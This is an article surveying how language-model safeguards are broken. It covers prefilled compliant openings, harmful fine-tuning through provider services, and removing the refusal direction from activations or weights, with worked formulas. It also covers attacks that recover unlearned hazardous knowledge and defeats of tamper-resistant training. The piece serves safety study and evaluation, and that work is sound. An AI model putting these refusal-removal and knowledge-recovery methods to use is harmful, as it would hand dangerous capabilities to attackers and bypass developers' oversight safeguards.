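Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after what Miller (2026) describes in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* as a national security review. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. If the model had been open-weight, neither the suspension nor the new filter would have affected copies that people had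 already downloaded.

To head off similar disputes, Anthropic has drafted a scale that scores a jailbreak's severity by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easily others can find it. In one example, a jailbreak leads a model to the Log4Shell vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A developer's guarantee based on this scale can therefore become true or false without any change to the model.

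### Choosing the first words

A refusal in a chat window may be only the most likely of several possible answers. Suppose a model starts to comply with a certain request once in 1,000 tries, and 80 percent of those starts lead to a harmful answer. Each try then has a 0.08 percent chance of success, and a user who can only resend the request needs about 1,000 tries for a better-than-even chance. If the interface lets the user write the first words of the answer, the user can begin it with compliance, and a single try succeeds 80 percent of the time. The weights are the same in both cases, but the second user skips the opening tokens, where training had most of its effect.

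Token probabilities help a user less directly, by letting them keep each rewording that makes a compliant first word more likely, even while the model still refuses. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used them in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* to jailbreak every model they tested that provided them, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The Claude models of the time didn't reveal probabilities, but they did accept prefilled openings, which were enough to jailbreak them.

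Newer models are less affected by a compliant opening. Kuo and colleagues started each of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmful requests with the same compliant words. Depending on the test set, the share of harmful answers rose from between 5 and 13 percent to between 10 and 20 percent. On one of those sets, the share for a smaller model with 3 billion weights rose from 16 to 37 percent. The arithmetic above therefore overstates the effect of a fixed opening on a recent model, which often refuses a few words later. Kuo and colleagues note that an opening tailored to the request could have a larger effect.

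The leading companies have mostly withdrawn these options, so such attacks now chiefly concern open-weight models.

### Fine-tuning through a provider

A customer with access to fine-tuning can remove refusals without seeing the weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary harmless instructions also weakened refusal, though much less. Both results make sense if refusal depends heavily on the probabilities of the first few tokens, because any training on answers that start helpfully can shift those probabilities.

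When a customer fine-tunes a model, the provider can screen the training examples, test the finished variant before the customer gets it, and keep its usual filters running when the customer uses it. Someone who alters a private copy runs it without those filters.

Screening should catch ten blatantly harmful examples, but it can't catch everything, as Davies, Winsor and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025). In their attack, every training example is harmless when read alone, and so is every later question and answer. The forbidden information is encoded in a pattern of small variations that only the customer can interpret. They used the method on OpenAI's service to get answers to harmful multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice answer carries very little information, so this is far from extracting a written procedure, but it shows that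 checking items one at a time can miss an attack no matter how well each item is screened.

A provider can look at the whole fine-tuning job instead. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini gave an AI agent the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to rate the risk. Across eight kinds of attack that simple screening had missed, the agent caught 56 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless jobs. Whether that is good enough depends on how rare attackers are. If 100 of every 100,000 jobs are malicious, the provider catches 56 and flags 999 innocent ones, so its staff have to clear about 18 honest customers for every attacker they find. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which will end this problem for its models.

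### A direction for refusal

People who can read and overwrite activations don't need to search for a wording or train anything. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, recorded the activations at a chosen point and averaged each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction:

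$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

To remove it from an activation vector $h$, they subtracted the part of $h$ that lies along $r$:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the activations average $(4, 5)$ for harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. For the harmful average, $r \cdot h = 0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6.4$, and subtracting $6.4\,r = (3.84, 5.12)$ leaves $(0.16, -0.12)$. For the harmless average, $r \cdot h = 1.4$, and subtracting $1.4\,r = (0.84, 1.12)$ also leaves $(0.16, -0.12)$. The two averages are now identical, so later layers can't use them to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

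Removing the component along $r$ leaves the rest of each request's position unchanged. For example, a request at $(6, 4)$ moves to $(1.92, -1.44)$, which has no component along $r$ but the same component as before along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$. This is why the model can stop refusing and still understand the question.

After this subtraction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones, which shows that the direction helps cause refusal. A difference between averages alone could have been a by-product.

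Kuo and colleagues removed the direction by editing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 5–13 percent to 85–97 percent. These figures are the best case for an attacker, because the team made up to 96 altered versions of the model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. A person with just one altered version should expect a lower rate. Even so, editing the weights raised the rate far more than a compliant opening did on the same model.

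Later research has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found several directions that each control refusal, as well as whole cones of such directions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues reported in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that a model's representation of a request as harmful is distinct from whatever triggers the refusal, so suppressing the refusal can leave the representation of harm in place. Kuo and colleagues found that in a small altered model, the activations for some harmful requests drifted towards those for harmless ones as the answer went on, but the model still refused. The single direction is probably one very effective way to control a mechanism with several parts, which is little comfort for safety because an attacker needs only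 one way that works.

### With a private copy

Someone who can only overwrite activations has to repeat the subtraction every time the model runs. Someone with the weights can build it in. If $W$ is a matrix whose output a layer adds to the running total, then

$$W' = (I - r r^{\top})\,W$$

has an output with no component along $r$, whatever the input. Making the same change to every matrix that writes to the total leaves a model that can't produce the refusal direction at all. The result is an ordinary file of weights, the same size as before, that its maker can share.

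A private copy also lacks the filters, logs and bans of a hosted model. Davies's team found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Some developers have tried to train refusals that survive changes to the weights, but ordinary chat models don't have this training.

Altered models are easy to find. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted more than 8,600 repositories of models modified to weaken their safeguards. Many are probably repackaged versions of one another, so there are probably fewer distinct models. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests. They complied with 80 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for unmodified models. Downloads were concentrated among a small group of uploaders, which is consistent with most users downloading a modified model and few making their own.

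### Casual misuse

Refusal can be worth having even though experts defeat it, because most people who ask a chatbot for something harmful aren't experts and won't spend seven hours on it. This argument is convincing for a hosted chatbot, where someone who asks on impulse is refused and each further attempt takes time and leaves a record. It is nearly as convincing for API access, now that the leading companies no longer let customers write the opening of the model's reply. It is weaker for provider fine-tuning but still applies, since the customer has to assemble training data, pay for the job and get it past the provider's checks.

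Refusal mostly fails as a safeguard for open-weight models. The original may refuse, but a copy altered not to refuse can be available on the same website and just as easy to download. Inconvenience still deters casual users, since running a capable model takes suitable hardware and some patience, and many people will only ever use the app on their phone. That inconvenience shrinks whenever somebody offers an altered model through their own chat window.

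## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Someone who removes a model's refusals can ask it for any knowledge it contains. A developer who plans to publish the weights, or fears they will leak, may therefore want to remove some of that knowledge. People also ask companies to delete their data, and publishers object to the use of their books. Retraining the model without the material can cost as much as the original training, and new requests keep arriving. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that gives the finished model a short extra round of training.

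### The model that never saw the data

The standard for unlearning is the model that retraining would have produced. In the notation of Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, $D$ is the training data, $D_f$ is the part the developer wants the model to forget and $D_r$ is the rest. If $A$ is the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure, the aim is

$$U(A(D), D_f) \approx A(D_r)$$

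The sign $\approx$ has a stricter meaning in exact unlearning than in approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning requires that the result be statistically indistinguishable from a retrained model, so that even the weights hold no trace of $D_f$. Approximate unlearning requires only similar behaviour, such as similar accuracy on questions about the forgotten data. Exact unlearning takes too much computation for large language models, and nearly all the methods used on them are approximate.

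A claim of exact unlearning applies to anyone trying to recover the knowledge, including someone who holds the weights, while a claim of approximate unlearning applies only to people who ask roughly what the testers asked. A model can meet the approximate standard by suppression, where the knowledge stays in the weights but the model stops using it. Such a model resembles one that learned a subject and was then trained to refuse questions about it.

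A model retrained without the data would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, and it could get more right by inferring answers from related facts. A model that got only 5 percent right would have to retain information about the correct answers to avoid them. The target for unlearning is therefore the retrained model's score, and a lower score can be a sign that the knowledge remains.

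Some unlearning methods don't change the weights. A developer can add a hidden instruction to avoid a subject, or use a second model during sampling to make unwanted tokens less likely. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that anyone with their own copy of the model can remove the instruction or the extra sampling step and recover the original model. The methods below all train the model further.

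### How the methods work

Gradient ascent is fine-tuning in reverse: it raises the loss $L$ on the forget data. Used alone it soon ruins the model, so developers add a retain term, which penalises damage on a sample $D_s$ of ordinary data. Training then maximises

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{z\in D_f}L(z;\theta)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{z\in D_s}R(z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\lambda$ sets how heavily damage counts. $R$ is either the ordinary loss on the text $z$ or the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's.

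The loss has no upper limit, because the negative logarithm of a probability grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. Gradient ascent therefore never reaches a maximum, and it keeps lowering the probability of an answer long after the model has stopped giving it.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forgotten answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises

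$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a setting. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. With $\beta=1$, this factor is 1 at the start of training. When the answer has become a tenth as likely as it was, the factor is 0.18, and at a thousandth it is 0.002, so training nearly stops.

Other methods scramble the model's activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks a random direction $u$ and trains the model to minimise

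$$\lVert h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x_s)-h_0(x_s)\rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the new and original models' activations in a chosen layer, $x_f$ is text from the forget data, $x_s$ is ordinary text, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. On the forbidden subject, later layers then receive something close to noise. When Che and colleagues used RMU, they trained only layers 5 to 7 of a 32-layer model. Whatever the other 29 layers had learned about the subject was still there.

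All of these methods can damage the rest of the model. To find out why, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, deleted one token of a question at a time and measured how much the log probability of the answer changed. When a model had forgotten a fact, the key words in the question no longer influenced its answer as they had before. When the training went on too long, no word in the question had much influence, and the model produced nonsense. They attribute this to a loss that penalises every token in the forget data, including common words like "get" and "did" that the model needs for everything else.

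### Asking for more than one answer

Testers usually check unlearning by asking each question once and having the program pick the most likely token at every step. Chatbots normally sample, and a user can ask again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. If $S_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the $j$th answer gives away, then

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\right]$$

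When every score is either 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers leaks. A model that leaks in 2 percent of its answers looks fairly safe in a single test, but the probability of at least one leak in 100 independent answers is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87 percent.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model with a billion weights on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They trained the model on all the authors, used several methods to make it forget 20 of them, and then drew 200 answers to each question about those 20. A separate program judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

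| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@8 | Leak@128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 29% | 64% | 89% |
| After NPO | 21% | 48% | 75% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 17% | 38% | 62% |
| After RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

NPO's 75 percent is less alarming next to the retrained model's 62 percent. The retrained model had never seen the 20 authors, so it must have been guessing, which is easy when a question asks what subject somebody writes about. NPO exceeded the retrained model by about 4 points for one answer and 12 points for 128. NPO's figures also grow much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. If every question leaked 21 percent of the time, at least one of 128 answers would almost certainly leak, so some questions must leak often and others hardly ever.

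RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples the model's answers during training and, when an answer leaks, adds it to the forget data. Its 4 percent is an excellent result if the developer only wants the model never to state the facts, but it is odd as unlearning, because a model that had never seen the authors would guess right far more often. The RULE model seems to have learned which answers to avoid, and someone with deeper access might be able to identify them.

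Leakage depended heavily on the sampling settings. The top-p setting limits sampling to the most likely tokens, with just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to $p$. With $p$ at 0.2, leaks on TOFU barely increased with the number of answers sampled, even at a temperature of 1. A company that sets $p$ itself can therefore prevent many of the leaks that would appear if its customers could choose it.

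Rewording a question can recover more forgotten answers than asking it repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly before unlearning, found the words that had mattered most to the answer, and added a short instruction to focus on them. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this brought back 51 percent of the forgotten answers about news articles, 31 percent about the Harry Potter books and 54 percent about hazardous biology, compared with 34, 15 and 31 percent for repeated sampling. The model always gave its single most likely answer to the reworded question, so the knowledge can't have been very hard to reach.

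An outsider would find this harder than those figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues identified the important words using the original model's log probabilities, which a customer of the unlearned model wouldn't normally have. They also tried various combinations of words for each question, and since the biology questions were multiple choice, some of the successes were probably lucky guesses.

### Reading the least likely tokens

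Gradient ascent leaves a trace that nobody can see in the text. Suppose a model has memorised that the last digit of somebody's postcode is 7, and that only the digits 3, 5, 7 and 9 are possible. Its logits are 4.6 for the 7 and 0 for the others. For one training step of size $\eta$ applied directly to the logits, gradient ascent changes the logit $z_j$ of each token by

$$\Delta z_j=\eta\,(p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=7])$$

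where $p_j$ is the token's current probability and the last term is 1 for the digit 7 and 0 for the rest. The 7 goes down and everything else goes up. As $p_7$ approaches zero, the 7 still falls by almost the full $\eta$ at every step. Suppose training stops when its logit is 6 below the others.

| Digit | Original model | After gradient ascent | Retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 97% | 0.08% | 25% |
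| 3, 5 and 9, each | 1% | 33% | 25% |

A user who sees only text will almost never get a 7 and may conclude that the model has forgotten it, but someone who sees all the probabilities will notice that one digit is about 400 times less likely than any other. The retrained model has no such gap, because nothing in its training singled out the 7.

Hu and colleagues tested this on real models. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and trained models with 7 and 8 billion weights until the models had memorised every detail. They then made the models forget some of the details. To recover a postcode, they supplied the beginning of the answer and, at each position, took the least likely letter or digit, whichever the postcode format required.

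After gradient ascent with a Kullback–Leibler retain term, the 7-billion-weight model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with strings of meaningless digits. Its least likely characters matched the true ones up to 97 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. The 97 percent figure is for single characters, not whole postcodes, and the test covered only five people. The unlearning almost certainly caused the match, because a retrained model's least likely characters matched no better than its ordinary answers.

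Hu and colleagues also tracked forgetting during training with one version of gradient ascent. The model's ordinary answers moved steadily further from the truth while its least likely tokens moved closer to it, so more unlearning made the information easier to recover for anyone with access to the logits. Higher learning rates could remove this trace of the information, but they left the model nearly useless.

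NPO mostly resisted this kind of recovery, as one would expect from a method whose updates weaken as unlearning proceeds, but some information remained. When Hu and colleagues searched for the complete postcodes that were most likely under the NPO model, their best candidate was closer to the correct postcode than the best of the same number of random guesses.

Training a model to reply "I don't know" did much worse. On birth years, the 7-billion-weight model's average error was 82 percent of the maximum when it answered freely. When Hu and colleagues restricted it to digits that could form a plausible year and took the most likely ones, the error fell to 3 percent. The method amounts to refusal training, which changes the first few words of the answer but leaves the knowledge in the model.

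An interface that returns logits for only the 20 most likely tokens hides the trace of gradient ascent, which sits at the bottom of a list that may run to 100,000 tokens. Someone with a private copy of the model can read the whole list. Even through the interface, the trace would show if the 20 tokens happened to include nine of the ten digits, because the missing one would stand out. Letting customers raise the logits of tokens they chose would also weaken the protection, since they could lift all the digits into the top 20.

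### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of access levels for unlearning, and found that fine-tuning nearly always did at least as well as the best attack on the input. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, and applied eight unlearning methods to make it forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved each method's model at eight points during training, which gave 64 models, and added one that other researchers had published.

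They measured each model's knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Then they attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the input, four through automated search and one with a human-written prefix. Two altered the activations, one deleted 15 percent of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. Each input attack had to add the same text to every question, so that it couldn't succeed by steering the model to a particular option.

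The table gives the share of questions a model answered correctly, for the best version from several methods. The last column is a score for ordinary conversation.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
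| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

ELM trains a model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the subject. In a plain test, the trained model scored 24 percent, which is what guessing would give, so the unlearning appeared completely successful. The best input attack recovered about a third of the lost score. Part of that gain may have come from better test-taking, because the same kind of attack also added 5 points to the original model, which had not undergone unlearning. The best tampering attack recovered all of the lost score.

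Fine-tuning also took far less computation than attacking the input. One of the automated searches for an input needed between 5,120 and 25,600 runs of the model, while Che and colleagues count between 1 and 16 for the fine-tuning attacks. They describe all the fine-tuning as taking at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but the settings they list include runs of 50 steps on 400 examples, so some of the strongest recoveries may have taken more than 16 steps.

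The most telling result comes from the shortest run, a single training step on 64 passages from biology papers that Che and colleagues had classed as harmless. That step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless biology can't teach a model the answers to questions about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights, and the step undid whatever was blocking it.

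TAR, which was designed to survive fine-tuning, was the exception. Only one of nine runs raised its score by more than 10 points. But the model could barely hold a conversation, which makes its resistance much less impressive.

Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could help predict how a model would fare against new input attacks. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, which suggests that many of them exploit related weaknesses. Attacking the activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text best predicted how well input attacks worked. When the researchers used four attacks to predict the worst result from any input attack, the correlation was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering.

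That gain is modest, and there was no consistent gain in predicting the average input attack. The result may understate the value of tampering, because the two strongest input attacks in the study worked in similar ways. Each therefore predicted the other well, but a new kind of attack might resemble neither. The predictions did not carry over well to a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. A developer can reasonably use tampering to look for weaknesses in a model that it will sell only through a chat window, but shouldn't expect it to predict performance on tasks it hasn't tested.

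A smaller experiment on nine models, using harmful requests instead of biology questions, gave similar results. In eight of the nine, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. The exception was a model whose maker had trained it to comply with everything. All the models in both experiments derive from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so larger models or other families may behave differently.

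### Rounding, prompting and retraining

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, can accidentally undo unlearning. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.408. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns both numbers into 0.40, which erases the change. Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rounding brought back some forgotten knowledge on standard benchmarks.

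Storing the weights in fewer bits recovered little of the researchers' own invented private data. After gradient ascent with a Kullback–Leibler term, one of their models got social insurance numbers completely wrong, and it still did so when its weights were stored in 8 or 4 bits. Choosing the digits the model rated least likely cut the error to 11 percent of the maximum, but rounding the weights to 4 bits first raised it to 80 percent because the rounding damaged the remaining trace of the numbers. Differences in how hard the models were trained may explain some of this, and so may the kind of knowledge. A fact about the world is linked to many other facts, but a random nine-digit number has no such links, so even slight damage to the memory produces a wrong number.

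Xu and colleagues found a case in which further training restored a model's accuracy on forgotten text, while the other methods they tried had almost no effect. They made a model with 6 billion weights forget scientific abstracts and computer code through 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent, to simulate 100 successive deletion requests. Its accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9 percent to zero. Quantisation, reworded prompts, a jailbreak and five worked examples in the prompt each left accuracy between 0 and 0.03 percent. Training on the forgotten text raised it to 78.2 percent, and training on a tenth of that text raised it to 67 percent.

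This result is compatible with the successes that Zhang and colleagues had with reworded prompts, because the models were in very different states. Theirs had lost particular facts and could still answer other questions. The model in Xu and colleagues' test had collapsed on everything, including the text it was supposed to retain, so it couldn't make use of any prompt. The collapse also makes the recovery harder to interpret. Training on an equal amount of unrelated text raised accuracy on the forgotten text to 66 percent, but much of that gain must come from the model regaining a general ability to continue sentences and code. A comparison with a retrained model would show how much specific knowledge also returned.

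Someone who can read a model's activations can get some indication of whether retraining will restore unlearned knowledge. Xu and colleagues recorded the activations of the original and unlearned models on the same text, and measured how far the average had moved in the two directions along which the original activations varied most. The distance was about 12 after 100 rounds of gentle unlearning, and the model recovered when retrained, whereas after 100 harsh rounds the distance was about 133 and the model didn't recover. Before retraining, accuracy was close to zero in the harsh case and only 9 percent in the gentle one, so the answers alone gave little sign of the difference.

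These distances don't mean the same thing in every model. In the same study, one Qwen model recovered from a distance of 40, while a Llama model failed to recover from 34. To interpret a distance, an auditor would need the original model for comparison and some experience with that model family, and could still only predict whether the model would recover.

The harsh training did remove the knowledge for practical purposes, but it also removed everything else the model could do. Xu and colleagues looked for settings that would remove only the target. The best one applied gradient ascent only to the weights that mattered most for the text to be forgotten. Accuracy on that text fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, and training on unrelated text restored it only to 31.5 percent. The model also lost 14 points on the text it should have kept. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible",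 and the caution is warranted because they didn't test training on any of the forgotten text, which had been the most effective way to restore the other models.

### Privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

Requests to delete personal data are the hardest to satisfy with present methods. If a company gives customers only text and controls the sampling, suppression may well keep a postcode from reaching them. But the European Union's right to erasure concerns data that the company holds, and the company has the logits and the weights. Hu and colleagues argue that methods which leave the weights unchanged can't satisfy that right. The same reasoning counts against gradient ascent, at least when the company could recover the postcode from its own model.

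Attacks that train a model on the secret they are meant to recover matter less for privacy than for other purposes, because an attacker who already has a postcode learns nothing when the model repeats it. The attacks that matter for privacy start without the secret, such as reading the model's least likely tokens. Private data is also easier to test for than other knowledge. One person's postcode can't be worked out from another's, so a model that produces the right one more often than chance still has it.

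Copyright complaints are usually about a model reproducing somebody's wording. A company that runs its own model can combine unlearning with a filter that compares answers with the protected text, and then it may not matter much what remains in the weights. Rare leaks still matter, because a popular service produces millions of answers. The tests are poorly suited to copyright, though. On a benchmark of questions about BBC articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that NPO's leak score rose from 0.23 for one answer to 0.94 for 128, but the questions asked about facts, and copyright generally protects the way an article is written. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter and try to recover the text.

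Unlearning hazardous knowledge gives a hosted model some protection. The best of five input attacks recovered only 2 points against the strongest method in Che and colleagues' comparison. Unlearning also helps when a jailbreak gets past refusal training, because the model may then give a wrong answer. But it adds little once customers can fine-tune the model. One step of training on harmless biology papers undid most of the methods, and a provider that screened training data for dangerous biology would have no obvious reason to reject those papers.

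Unlearning of this kind hardly delays an attacker who knows how to fine-tune an open-weight model or can download a copy with the knowledge restored. The model's developer would do better to filter the material out before training, or to use tamper-resistant training if it can be made to work without badly damaging the model.

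## Safeguards built to survive changes to the weights

A few steps of fine-tuning undo ordinary refusal training and unlearning, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand more training. No safeguard can withstand every attacker, because someone with enough data and computing power could train a new model without it. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, measured by the training steps, data and computing power an attacker needs to undo a safeguard, and by how much of the model's usefulness the attack destroys.

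Suppose an attack $a$ turns the protected weights $\theta$ into $a(\theta)$ at a cost $c(a)$, and tests give every model a harmfulness score $H$ and a usefulness score $U$. The model's tamper resistance is the cost of the cheapest attack that makes it harmful enough and leaves it useful enough:

$$R(\theta)=\min_a\left\{c(a)\;:\;H(a(\theta))\ge h,\;\;U(a(\theta))\ge(1-\delta)\,U(\theta)\right\}$$

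Here $h$ is the level of harm that matters and $\delta$ is the share of usefulness the attacker can tolerate losing. Every successful attack puts an upper limit on $R$, but failed attacks don't establish a lower limit, because an untried method may need fewer resources.

The safeguard can also make the model less useful. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that overwriting a model with noise would make it very tamper-resistant but useless.

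### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR, the method that held up best against fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' comparison but left the model barely able to hold a conversation. TAR starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. In each round, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how far the copy has recovered the forbidden knowledge. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The whole procedure minimises

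$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where the average runs over a set of rehearsed attacks. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked copy is still safe, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ penalises damage on ordinary text. The two constants set how much each goal counts.

Computing the exact gradient of the first term would mean working backward through all 64 steps of the rehearsed attack. To avoid this, TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight.

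The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss on the forbidden text, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which it fell again. Rewarding the attacked copy for spreading its probability evenly over the possible next tokens worked better, and eventually hindered the rehearsed attack throughout.

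They then tried 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The unprotected model answered 70.5 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A model treated with RMU scored 31 percent before the attacks and averaged 65 percent after them, while a model treated with TAR rose only from 28 to an average of 35 percent. TAR also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 67 to 55 percent. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals did less well. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for the ordinary model.

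An average over 26 attacks is a poor measure of security, though, because an attacker needs only one that works and can try them all on a private copy of the model.

### Making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach. Their method, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that learning harmful material damages everything else the model can do. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM minimises the cosine of the angle between them:

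$$L_{\text{sd}}=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

A small step of harmful fine-tuning changes the weights by $-\eta\,g_a$, which changes the ordinary loss by about $-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$. If both gradients have length 1, the cosine between them is −0.6 and $\eta$ is 0.01, each step raises the ordinary loss by about 0.006. Over hundreds of steps, these increases could ruin the model, provided the two gradients keep opposing each other as the weights change.

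A short attack might stop before the damage became serious. SEAM therefore adds a term that pushes the model away from harmful answers, which gives the attacker further to travel, and another that trains it to refuse. The full loss is

$$L=L_{\text{ul}}+\alpha L_{\text{up}}+\beta L_{\text{sd}}$$

where $L_{\text{ul}}$ is the unlearning term, $L_{\text{up}}$ the refusal term, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Minimising $L_{\text{sd}}$ requires the gradient of a gradient, which is too expensive to compute exactly for a large model. Wang and colleagues estimate it by shifting the weights very slightly and measuring how $g_a$ and $g_b$ change.

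They describe the result as a no-win situation for the attacker, since gentle fine-tuning leaves the model refusing and aggressive fine-tuning wrecks it. But the attacker still has the original weights, so if the model collapses, they lose one training run and can start again with different settings.

### Thousands of steps claimed, several hundred found

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), designers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but independent testers have found that the best methods resist only several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the different units, because each step usually processes many examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only 313 steps.

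Estimates of how much fine-tuning TAR withstands differ even though all are measured in steps. Its designers originally claimed that it withstood 5,000 steps, but they claim "hundreds" in the current version of their paper. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, largely undid TAR's protection with runs of 1,000 steps, using the designers' model, code and attacks.

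Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biology score back to about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues mostly repeated the same attacks, running each one five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. The scores Tamirisa and colleagues published fell within the range of these runs, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60 percent. An attacker with a private copy of the model can repeat a failed run, which needs only more computing time.

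RepNoise, a defence that pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, had a similar problem. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code never shuffled the training data, so every run of an attack gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack. This happened at two of the training speeds the designers had tested.

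Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues made small changes to the training procedure, such as replacing the designers' training code with a widely used public library. They found that some of TAR's resistance came from very large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which disrupted the weights and broke the model. Training that began more gently avoided this and succeeded consistently. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that LoRA fine-tuning largely broke the safeguard, but they hadn't emphasised this in their security claims.

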